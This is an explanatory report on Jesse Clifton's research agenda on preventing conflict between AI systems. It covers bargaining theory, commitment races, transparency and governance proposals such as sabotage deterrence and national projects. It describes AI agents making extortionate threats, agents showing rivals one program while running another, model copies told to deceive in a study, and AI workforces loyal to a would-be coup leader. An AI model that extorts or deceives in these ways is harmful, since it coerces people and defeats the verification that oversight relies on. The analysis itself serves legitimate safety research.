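# Jesse Clifton on strategy and governance for preventing conflict between AI systems

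## What Clifton asked and the theory of conflict behind it

Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is a research agenda on the risk that powerful AI systems, or people who rely on them, will fail to settle their disputes and end up in destructive conflict. Clifton takes the term "transformative AI" from Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, who used it for AI that brings about a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term covers powerful but narrow tools used by people as well as a single machine with its own goals. The agenda's second section, "AI strategy and governance", is about who will hold power when such systems arrive, which promises and threats they will be able to make credible, and what policy could do about either. The later sections are mostly technical and draw on game theory,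 machine learning and the philosophy of rational choice.

The agenda appeared in instalments on the online forum LessWrong in December 2019 and as one document in January 2020. Its publisher was the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which then used the name of its parent body, the Effective Altruism Foundation. CLR aims to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering that is large relative to all the suffering expected in the future. Clifton is the only named author, but he says that notes by Lukas Gloor contributed substantially to the strategy section and that parts of the passage on commitment and transparency draw on notes by Anni Leskelä.

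Clifton studied statistics and specialised in reinforcement learning (training software by reward). He led CLR's research group on the causes of conflict and later became CLR's executive director. In the announcement by the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), he wrote that he left that post in January 2025 because he had become convinced that we cannot tell whether work against s-risks lowers or raises expected suffering.

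### The motive and the questions

The agenda exists because of concern about threats. In the preface to the series, the Center on Long-Term Risk named malevolence, accident and conflict as possible sources of s-risk, and placed conflict among the most important and most neglected. It was especially worried about strategic threats, made by AI agents or by people with AI help, against parties with altruistic values. Many of these would be compellent threats, meant to make the target do something, as in extortion. A comment under the preface by the editor of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, helps explain why conflict stands out. An AI system that cares nothing for people has no particular reason to make them suffer and might as easily do without them, but an extortionist facing a compassionate target does have such a reason, and may carry out the threat.

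CLR did not expect every reader to put s-risks first. Clifton told one commenter that he had looked for research directions that matter especially for s-risk but that people with other priorities would also find valuable. A war between states armed with transformative AI would be a disaster on almost any moral view, and Clifton thinks the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the capabilities of the parties. The newsletter's editor partly agreed, finding the agenda a sensible focus for someone who thinks s-risks matter far more than human extinction. For others, the editor expected more from technical work on AI that is merely indifferent to people, a problem that seemed both more likely and easier to work on. But the editor thought the agenda might prove quite important for strategy research, so the objection applies least to the section on governance.

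Clifton opens that section by asking whether transformative AI will leave a unipolar world, with one dominant actor, or a multipolar one, with power spread among several, and which is less prone to catastrophe. He then turns to credible commitments, which are promises or threats that others have reason to believe will be carried out. He worries about commitment races, in which each side tries to bind itself first so that the other must give way, and asks whether mutual transparency (letting parties or their AI systems inspect one another's workings or plans) would ease or worsen them. He next considers misalignment scenarios, in which AI systems pursue goals their operators did not intend. He asks whether those goals would be close to the intended ones (a near miss) or wholly alien, and whether well-aligned systems could cooperate with misaligned ones. Under "other directions" he lists the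 balance between attack and defence, and case studies of nuclear deterrence, ransomware and hostage-taking. He ends by asking whether the research itself could do harm, for instance by making extortion more effective.

Clifton recommends no policy in answer to these questions. He comes closest to taking a position when he remarks that a single dominant actor looks safer at first sight, since it would have nobody left to fight, but he immediately qualifies this. He also lists as an open question whether theoretical work of this kind can influence governance at all.

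### Why rational parties fight

Clifton wants to prevent cooperation failure, his broad term for harmful inefficiency in interactions between actors, including war, coercion and lasting social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate, but each has a reason not to. His version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has two players who each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each player loses less by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 2. Scholars have long described arms races this way, because neither state wants to disarm while its rival builds weapons.

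Bargaining failure, a narrower idea, is an outcome that leaves every party much worse off than an agreement they could have reached. War is the standard case. Clifton draws on James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a classic of international relations. Fearon set aside wars caused by irrational leaders, or by leaders who leave soldiers and citizens to suffer the harm, and asked what could explain the rest. Both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war produced, because they would have kept what the fighting destroyed. An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevented such an agreement. It isn't enough that each side expected to benefit from war, or that no world government existed to prevent it. Fearon identified three possible obstacles to agreement.

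Private information is what one party knows about its own strength, costs or resolve and the other does not. Two rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate of who would win, so a disagreement between them must come from evidence that only one of them has. They could share that evidence, but a weak state gets a better deal if it seems strong, so its rival discounts even honest claims. Secrecy can also cause rivals to misjudge each other's strength. Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish on the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Nish wrote that many Russians held Japan's forces in derision, perhaps because the Japanese army deliberately concealed what it could do. The British, as recent allies of Japan, had a better idea of its capabilities.

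Parties may also be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Without a court or police force to enforce it, a deal that suits both sides now can collapse because one side will later want to break it and the other expects this. The usual example is a state that expects to grow stronger.

Finally, the stakes may be indivisible. Fearon's example is the Spanish throne, which two princes cannot share. He found this explanation the least convincing, since states can pay each other compensation, trade one issue against another, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argues that war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, and one that destroys part of the prize. A lottery that has the same odds but destroys nothing is better for both sides, so a peaceful alternative always exists. But the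 two sides may have no assurance that the loser will accept the result. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which saves both litigants money but is of little use if the loser can still go to court. That leaves two rationalist explanations of war, private information and the inability to commit, and Clifton builds his agenda on them.

### A simulated war

Clifton turns Powell's argument into an example he calls simulated conflict. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost each country *c*. Fighting is then worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If both trust a computer simulation of the war, which the first country wins with the same probability *p*, they could run it once and give the territory to the winner. Their expected payoffs would be *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, each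 *c* more than the payoff from fighting.

Suppose the territory is worth 100, the first country has a 0.6 chance of winning, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second, while the simulation is worth 60 to the first and 40 to the second. If the land is divisible, they don't need a simulation, because any split that gives the first country between 40 and 80 is better than war for both. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width, 40, is the sum of what the two countries would lose by fighting.

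Both sides might instead be optimistic. If the first country puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and the second puts its own at 0.7, the first expects 80 − 20 = 60 from war and the second expects 70 − 20 = 50. Neither will accept less, so together they demand 110. There is only 100 to divide, so no split is acceptable to both.

The two sides could have settled if they had been less optimistic. With estimates of 0.7 and 0.6, they would demand 50 and 40, which leaves 10 to spare. Higher costs of war would also have made a settlement possible. At a cost of 30 each, the original estimates of 0.8 and 0.7 produce the same demands of 50 and 40. Disagreement about the odds eliminates the bargaining range only when it outweighs the combined costs of fighting. Clifton cites a related theorem by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay for the case where each side's military strength is private but the costs of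 war are common knowledge. A peaceful settlement then exists only if those costs are large enough, because it has to offer each side as much as the strongest version of that side could expect to win by fighting.

In theory, a faithful simulator could let even the two optimists avoid war. Each would expect to win the simulation as often as it expects to win the war, so one would value the simulation at 80 and the other at 70, well above the 60 and 50 they expect from fighting. But the simulator needs true data about both armies, which each side has reason to withhold or falsify, and the loser must then give up the land. Private information and the inability to commit therefore remain obstacles. Clifton adds that parties who cannot agree on the odds might let a trusted third party estimate them from public data, but they would then have to agree on the third party, and may end up bargaining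 over that choice instead.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still pursues the idea that parties could change how they settle a conflict to everyone's benefit. It now works on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists them among its main lines of research.

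Extortion wastes value much as war does. In one of Clifton's models, a target who gives in to a threat loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. With no threat, both get zero. Once the target has refused, the threatener gains nothing by losing 2 to hurt it, so a rational target should refuse. But the threat becomes credible if the threatener has visibly given up the option of backing down. If the target has meanwhile committed to never giving in, the threatener carries out the threat and both get their worst result, as in the game of Chicken.

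### What AI might change

All of this assumes rational parties, and Clifton doubts that AI systems or their operators will always be rational. Training can leave a system with rules of thumb instead of consistent preferences, and a human overseer brings human habits. In laboratory bargaining games, people commonly reject an unfair offer even though they then get nothing, which amounts to carrying out a threat that leaves them worse off. Fearon's two mechanisms only partly explain conflict between such parties. Clifton still expects advanced AI to alter the conditions those mechanisms depend on, and he names three abilities that may change.

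The ability to make credible commitments matters most for governance. AI systems may be able to show one another how they will act, or build devices that hold them to their word, in ways that governments cannot. This would help with the loser who will not hand over the territory, but it would help the extortionist just as much. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly warns that whatever lets an agent bind itself to cooperate may also let it make believable threats. Clifton adds that AI could make credibility harder to achieve in some respects, since machines lack the signals that evolution gave people, such as visible anger.

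AI systems may also be able to modify themselves or design their successors, so they could perhaps change their goals in the middle of a crisis, which a state cannot do. Clifton discusses Tobias Baumann's proposal of surrogate goals. An agent adopts an extra goal whose frustration does no real harm, in the hope that extortionists will threaten that goal instead of what the agent truly values.

The ability to model other agents also matters. A system that could predict a rival's strength and resolve would depend less on the rival's honesty. In the example above, the first country puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while the second puts the first's chance at only 0.3. Better prediction might close that gap before they fought. An extortionist could use the same skill to identify which targets are likely to pay.

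## Whether one dominant actor would be safer than several

Clifton writes that a unipolar outcome is "prima facie preferable" for preventing cooperation failures, because a single dominant actor has nobody to fight, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance". But he doubts that the analysis is so simple, given what international relations scholars have written about the safety of different distributions of power.

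Clifton asks three questions about the distribution of power. The first is whether AI capabilities will jump, which one might expect to favour a single winner, or grow gradually. The second is which distribution carries the least risk of catastrophic cooperation failure, all things considered. The third is which policies could concentrate or spread AI capabilities, if there were good reason to do either, without severe side effects such as an arms race.

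### What the Cold War debate was about

The scholars Clifton cites debated a slightly different question: whether two great powers were safer than many, rather than whether one was safer than several. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that two were safer. Each superpower had only the other to fear, so it watched the other closely and responded to every gain. Each could do this by building up its own forces, and losing an ally mattered little. Waltz thought this left less room for miscalculation than a world of shifting alliances.

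Karl Deutsch and David Singer took the other side the same year in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. Two powers form only one pair, while five form ten, and a government that quarrels with another over one issue may need its help on the next. A government watching four rivals can also give each only a quarter of its attention on average, which makes it harder for any two governments to drive each other into an arms race. Even so, Deutsch and Singer expected a world of many powers to become unstable in the long run, and valued it mainly for buying time.

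This literature gives Clifton a reason for caution but doesn't show whether one power is safer than several. Waltz's argument supports a balance between two AI powers only if each side can see the other's gains and match them in time, and AI makes both conditions doubtful.

### The case for concentration

The best argument for a single dominant actor is that it would weaken both causes of war Clifton builds on, private information and the inability to commit. If one actor is far stronger than all the others, everyone knows who would win a war, and that actor can enforce agreements among the rest much as a state enforces contracts between its citizens.

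A dominant actor also has no rival pressuring it to rush. Miles Brundage argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that fierce competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. He expects the consequences to grow as developers approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

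The obvious way to concentrate AI in one state is a national project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares a US national project with three alternatives. Under the project, the US government would take a leading part in development, deny powerful AI to China and other rivals, and probably try to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than human experts. The alternatives are light regulation of competing companies, a world in which great powers threaten to sabotage each other's projects, and a global halt, which the team favours. The team's ratings of the four options are its own judgement.

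| Scenario | War | Loss of control | Misuse | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | High | Low | High |
| Light regulation | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The team credits the national project with limiting the spread of dangerous AI and providing one place to apply safeguards. But it rates the risk of war higher than under light regulation, even though a national project is the most direct attempt to create the unipolar world that is supposed to prevent war. It also rates the risk of lock-in as high, meaning the danger that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

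Whoever controls the dominant project could also turn it against fellow citizens. Someone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to obey, and they can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, discusses how a head of state, a military officer or the leader of an AI company might instead build an AI workforce loyal to one person, perhaps in ways that are hard to detect, and use it to control armies of robots and drones.

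Dominance abroad also doesn't guarantee peace at home. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein points out that most wars today are civil wars, and that they cause most war deaths. Goldstein studies possible wars between people and AI systems, and he limits the bargaining theory to parties of roughly comparable strength. It doesn't apply to a human who steps on an anthill, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by doing as it likes. A world with one dominant actor might be peaceful for the same reason, but that actor could coerce everyone else without a war, and Clifton counts coercion as a cooperation failure.

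### Whether a lead in AI would bring dominance

Fearon doubts that AGI would make any state dominant. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with AGI would still be vulnerable to nuclear attack. To remove that threat, it would need either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. For a first strike, it would have to find the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores, and destroy them all at about the same time. Nobody could rehearse such an operation, so nobody could reliably estimate its chance of success. Even if the state had a perfect missile shield, a rival could smuggle bombs into its cities.

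Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7% of the United States'. Before nuclear weapons, a state like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more. He concludes that reaching AGI first would give a state only limited leverage over a nuclear rival.

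If he is right, one state could lead in AI by a wide margin and the world would still be multipolar in the ways that matter most for war. He is more worried about individuals and small groups who could use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. They could also threaten a dominant actor, so the compellent threats that concern the Center on Long-Term Risk would not disappear in a unipolar world.

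### Balance through sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take the prospect of dominance much more seriously. They think superintelligence could give one state what they call a strategic monopoly on power. The leading state could threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of its AI or lost it, so the rivals would threaten to sabotage the project by covertly degrading its training runs, hacking it, or in the extreme case bombing its data centres.

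The proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, because data centres are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, allow some transparency into their data centres, and build them far from cities.

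MAIM would keep the peace by preventing any state from getting far ahead. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the technical governance team objects that this requires good intelligence and reliable sabotage, both fast enough to stop a rival from turning its lead into a decisive advantage. Meeting those conditions might take so much cooperation that the arrangement would resemble the jointly monitored halt the team prefers.

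Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, considers how a state could prevent sabotage. A large missile strike would be easy to trace and would risk a severe response, but a state may be able to carry out small or covert attacks with little fear of punishment. Mueller mentions that a state could make its threats of retaliation more believable by placing AI facilities near civilians. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise the opposite because they want sabotage to remain possible without starting a war. The owner of a data centre wants any attack on it to look as dangerous as possible, so a state that expects to lead the race has little reason to follow that advice.

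### Why the transition is the weak point

Clifton's qualification about achieving dominance matters a lot because rivals can see when an actor is on its way to dominance. A small example, made up for this report, shows why they might fight.

Two sides divide a prize of 100 in each of three rounds. Either side can start a war, and the winner takes the prize in that round and all later ones. A war reduces each side's payoff by 10. At first each side has a 50% chance of winning, but both know that after the first round one side's chance will fall to 10%.

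If the declining side fights at once, it can expect half of 300, less 10, which is 140. If it keeps the peace instead, the most it can get from the first prize is all 100, which leaves 200 to be divided. The rising side could expect 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 from a war over that remainder, so it will concede no more than 30. Peace therefore gives the declining side at most 130, so it does better to attack.

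War gives each side 140, while an even split of all three prizes would give each 150. But the declining side could get its 150 only if the rising side gave up at least 50 in the last two rounds, when the rising side could fight instead and lose no more than 30. Even if the rising side sincerely promised the 50 beforehand, it would later do better by breaking the promise.

Clifton made the same point to a commenter on the agenda, who had suggested that parties who share their information and can divide the stakes would often not need credible commitments. The commenter reasoned that if both prefer a settlement to war, neither has an incentive to break it. Clifton replied that even with complete information and divisible stakes, a state expected to gain power may be unable to commit to the terms, so the state expected to lose power will sometimes wage a preventive war while it is still relatively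 strong. The commenter's reasoning holds in the first round of the example but not in the second.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining side's chance falls to 30% after the first round and reaches 10% only after the second. With two rounds left, the rising side can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 from war, so it would concede up to 70. The declining side could then get as much as 170 from peace, and the even split becomes possible. With the original sudden fall, the declining side could also do better by waiting if war reduced each side's payoff by more than 15.

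Goldstein applies the same logic to people and AI systems. He expects AI capabilities to rise in jumps, and perhaps exponentially if AI systems improve themselves, which would make it hard for either party to trust a bargain. He proposes capping increases in capability. In the three-round example, a cap would turn one large fall into several small ones.

In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. She sees a benefit in a faster and more transparent race, which would shorten this period. Her argument concerns private information, while the three-round example assumes there is none, so both may be correct. Rapid progress could lead to fewer wars caused by misjudgement but more caused by a justified fear of decline.

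History suggests that fear of decline doesn't usually lead to an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use, in which case it would not want to sabotage them. But he also stresses that leaders act on what they believe. Even if Fearon is right that the real shift in military power would be modest, a government that thought otherwise could still strike.

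The transition also makes Clifton's question about policy levers harder to answer. A national project or a strict denial of technology to rivals concentrates AI capabilities, but it also makes rivals expect to fall behind, which drives an arms race or a preventive attack. Spreading the capabilities avoids this but puts them within reach of more people who might misuse them.

### Whether progress is jumping

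In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published unusually direct evidence on the pace of progress. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Pachocki conceded that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Fearon's theory predicts that rivals will guard this kind of information.

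In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and Jean-Stanislas Denain of the AI evaluation organisation METR, working with a colleague, found that pretraining loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

That looks like a jump, but it may have an ordinary cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while OpenAI improved its models through later stages of training. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so two years of delayed progress came at once. On that view, the steep fall should end once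 OpenAI has caught up. Whatever the cause, a rival would still have faced a sudden shift.

Broader measures of capability show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration in three of four measures, beginning around when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A Swedish news site reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that two capability indices did not depart from their trends the way the loss did. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

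Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in AI capabilities, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's running thread begun in 2024. The thread compares the two leading American developers using Epoch AI's index of capabilities. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and its models dominated the frontier for a time, but Anthropic took the lead after its own rate roughly doubled in late 2025. METR estimates a similar acceleration for Anthropic, 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI probably accounts for much of the gain but has no decisive evidence.

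A burst of progress at one company has not yet produced a lasting monopoly. This is some evidence against the expectation, which Clifton mentions, that such jumps favour a unipolar outcome. But both companies are American, so their rivalry is limited evidence about the balance between states. A lead on benchmarks also does not give a company anything close to the power to disarm a rival.

### Attack and defence

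Clifton also asks how AI will change the balance between offence and defence. According to a long-standing theory, war is more likely when attacking is easier than defending, and a declining power is then more tempted to strike first. He singles out computer security, particularly whether the leading developers could protect themselves. If rivals can steal a model, its owner's lead may not last. The technical governance team expects such thefts because it doubts that companies can secure themselves against states in time.

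In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon guesses that AI will favour defence on the battlefield, because better surveillance and targeting help both sides but an attacker has to cross open ground. In cyber conflict, he finds the net effect unclear if both sides have similar AI, but thinks a large advantage for one side could greatly strengthen a conventional attack. He adds that a general fear of being hacked might encourage peace, because commanders who can't trust their own systems will hesitate to start complicated operations.

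### What would settle the disagreement

Evidence on the pace of progress should come first. If OpenAI's loss returns to its old trend in 2027, gw's explanation will look right and sudden shifts will be less of a worry. If the steep fall continues and other companies' figures show the same pattern, the three-round example will be more worrying. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which provides a first comparison.

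Sabotage deterrence depends on whether a state can detect and disrupt a rival's project before the rival turns a breakthrough into a decisive advantage. Governments could try to estimate how long each would take. If detection and disruption are reliably faster, a balance between AI powers could hold. The case for a single dominant actor needs evidence that laws and technical safeguards can stop the people in charge of the leading project from seizing power.

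The dispute between Fearon and Hendrycks over whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence will be the hardest to resolve. Tests of sensors and missile defences would narrow it, but by Fearon's argument nobody can test a disarming first strike without launching one. Governments would have to decide how much to fear a rival's lead in AI before they knew whether it could overcome deterrence.

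## Whether stronger commitments and transparency prevent conflict or provoke it

In the three-round example, a device that made promises binding would remove the declining side's reason to attack. But the rising side could also use the device to commit to attacking unless it got everything. Clifton leaves open which use would matter more.

Clifton points out that human societies gained a lot from better ways of committing, such as contracts that courts enforce. But the law enforces only some commitments. A merchant can ask a court to hold him to a delivery date, but an extortionist cannot publicly ask the state to jail him if he fails to carry out his threat. Clifton asks how different societies would be if people could commit to anything. AI systems that can rewrite their own code might come close to being able to do this.

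Transparency can also help or hurt. A country that watches its rival carefully will probably notice if the rival starts to build a doomsday device, and can act before the device is finished. But being watched also gives the rival a reason to build one, because a doomsday device only deters others if they can see it.

### What a crash costs

Clifton explains the danger with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In his version, each driver gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10. A driver who throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees this and can still steer.

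The game has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and a third in which each driver chooses at random. Clifton doesn't work out the odds for the third, but they follow from his table. If the other driver dares with probability *q*, swerving is worth −*q* on average and daring is worth (1 − *q*) − 10*q*. A driver will choose at random only if the two are equal, which happens when *q* is 0.1. So each driver dares 10% of the time, they crash 1% of the time, and each loses 0.1 on average.

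If each driver loses *L* in a crash instead of 10, each dares with probability 1/*L* and expects a payoff of −1/*L*. When *L* is 1,000, each dares once in a thousand games, they crash once in a million, and each expects to lose only 0.001 per game. The worse crash makes both drivers so much more careful that they lose less on average. This equilibrium doesn't support Clifton's worry that the losses from failed bargaining will grow with the power of the parties.

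The worry makes more sense if the drivers don't reach the equilibrium. Each may expect the other to give way, or may commit without knowing that the other already has. If such commitments caused a crash in 1% of games whatever the stakes, raising the loss from a crash from 10 to 1,000 would raise the expected loss from 0.1 to 10.

### Commitment races

Clifton takes the idea of a commitment race from Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). Kokotajlo considers agents that choose actions entirely for their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to a threat it believes unless it cares enough about its reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms to whoever commits later. Both agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each is better off committing while it still knows little.

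Committing first helps only if the other side learns of it before making its own commitment. A small extension of Clifton's game, which is not in his agenda, illustrates this. Suppose each side either races to commit to daring, or holds back and swerves. If only one side races, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both race, each is equally likely to be first, and the slower side swerves if it learns of the other's commitment in time. If it learns too late, both sides are committed to daring and they crash.

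| Chance that two racers' commitments overlap | How often each side races | Chance of a crash | Each side's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (seen at once) | Always | 0% | 0 |
| 5% | Always | 5% | −0.5 |
| 9% | Always | 9% | −0.9 |
| 50% | 20% | 2% | −0.2 |
| 100% (never seen in time) | 10% | 1% | −0.1 |

When each side sees the other's commitment at once, both race, one wins and nobody crashes. When neither ever sees it in time, a commitment is no different from simply daring, and the sides are back in Clifton's original game. (The last two rows assume that both sides choose at random, as in that game.)

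A short delay is worse than either extreme. With a 5% chance of overlap, each side prefers to race whatever its rival does. Racing gains 1 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and loses an average of 0.5 instead of 1 if the rival races. This turns the game from Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both sides race, and they crash five times as often as they would if neither could see anything. Once the chance of overlap passes 10%, racing against a rival that also races loses more on average than holding back, so the sides become more careful.

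Better monitoring could therefore increase the danger before reducing it. If monitoring goes from useless to working half the time, the chance of a crash rises from 1% to 2%, and it keeps rising until monitoring works about 90% of the time.

A side that judges the odds correctly never expects to lose more than 1, because it can always swerve. Much larger average losses require a mistake. If each side loses 1,000 in a crash and both race because they wrongly think an overlap is almost impossible, a true chance of 5% means each loses 50 on average.

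In his post, Kokotajlo considers the objection that devastating threats are rare among people today, so we should expect the same of AI. He answers that an AI system could commit itself by changing its code, while a person can't simply decide to stay resolved for life. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, or may care little about their reputation because they don't expect to meet other powerful agents. He isn't certain that the problem is big.

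One could also object that a very intelligent system would see the trap and avoid it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, proposed that a superintelligence could escape a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hoped the proposal could stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating to disaster. Kokotajlo's reply to the objection is that the race rewards early commitments, so a system may make its most important ones before it is wise enough to make them well.

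### Commitments with conditions

Clifton suggests that a party could avoid some crashes by committing to carry out its threat only if the other side refuses a particular division of the prize. If both sides name the same division, neither carries out its threat. He admits that this is brittle, because the two sides may have different ideas of a fair division.

Computer programs could make stronger commitments by reading each other's source code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

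*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extended this approach to private information. In its example, two countries are close to war over a territory. The first thinks the second's army is probably weak, so it offers too little to prevent a war if that army is strong. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and the first could then make a sneak attack. The second country therefore keeps inspectors out, and the war happens even though honest disclosure was possible.

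Conditional disclosure would solve this. The second country's device would reveal its secrets only to a device that bound the first country to the agreed settlement. If the first country submitted any other device, the second would reveal nothing and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that with such devices any efficient outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each party gets at least what it could secure while the others punished it. (An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.)

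The proof assumes that the parties start with the same beliefs about what each might be hiding, that nobody can disclose anything false, and that the commitment devices are binding. It also assumes that the parties submit their devices simultaneously and that each device can respond to the others, so the parties cannot race to commit first.

The theorem also covers outcomes that few people would call cooperative. A driver in Chicken can always limit the loss to 1 by swerving, so an arrangement in which one driver always dares and the other always swerves meets the theorem's condition. Conditional commitments can therefore make this one-sided outcome as stable as a fair settlement.

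In practice, Tennenholtz's program has the weakness that a trivial difference in the code makes it defect. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that runs the other programs to check whether they would cooperate. Programs that simulate each other could run forever, so theirs cooperates without checking with a small probability ε. A cheat can exploit this to gain at most (1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

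### Whether the code on display is the real code

An agent could show its rival a cooperative program and then run a different one. Clifton imagines two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither has verified that this program controls which button the other presses. He suggests that physical zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about an object without revealing anything else about it, might help with this kind of verification.

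DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that this is an obstacle. They add that sharing source code may give away private information that an agent wanted to reveal only conditionally. They propose that AI systems keep their strategy in a separate module, which they could show without exposing their secrets. Alternatively, copies of the systems could inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. Both ideas do more to protect secrets than to prove that the inspected code will govern what the agent does afterwards. Proving this is harder still for neural networks, whose commitments may be implicit in their weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

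Language models can already read simple strategies written as code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84% of the time even after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

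They then had copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs that could read their opponents' code before choosing a move. Copies told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. But in simulated populations where the more successful types spread, transparency didn't reliably favour cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either cooperators or deceivers was stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their own score replaced both types. The researchers guaranteed that the visible code was the code that ran, which is the hardest thing to guarantee between real rivals.

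### Open Skies and ransom payments

Clifton suggests the Treaty on Open Skies as a historical case of mutual inspection. He describes its flights as unmanned, but the treaty provides for unarmed aircraft with crews. It came into force in 2002 and let its members photograph one another's territory at a few days' notice. The host country could examine the aircraft and its sensors before the flight and send its own officials along. Each side could therefore check that a flight really was an inspection, which the two robots cannot do.

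Members carried out more than 1,500 flights, but the treaty did not survive the decline in relations between its two most important members. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and left in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021. Any member could withdraw with six months' notice, so the inspections themselves depended on a promise that nobody could enforce. Open Skies is also only a partial precedent for AI systems that read each other's code, because a photograph can show where a government's tanks are but not what it has committed to do with them.

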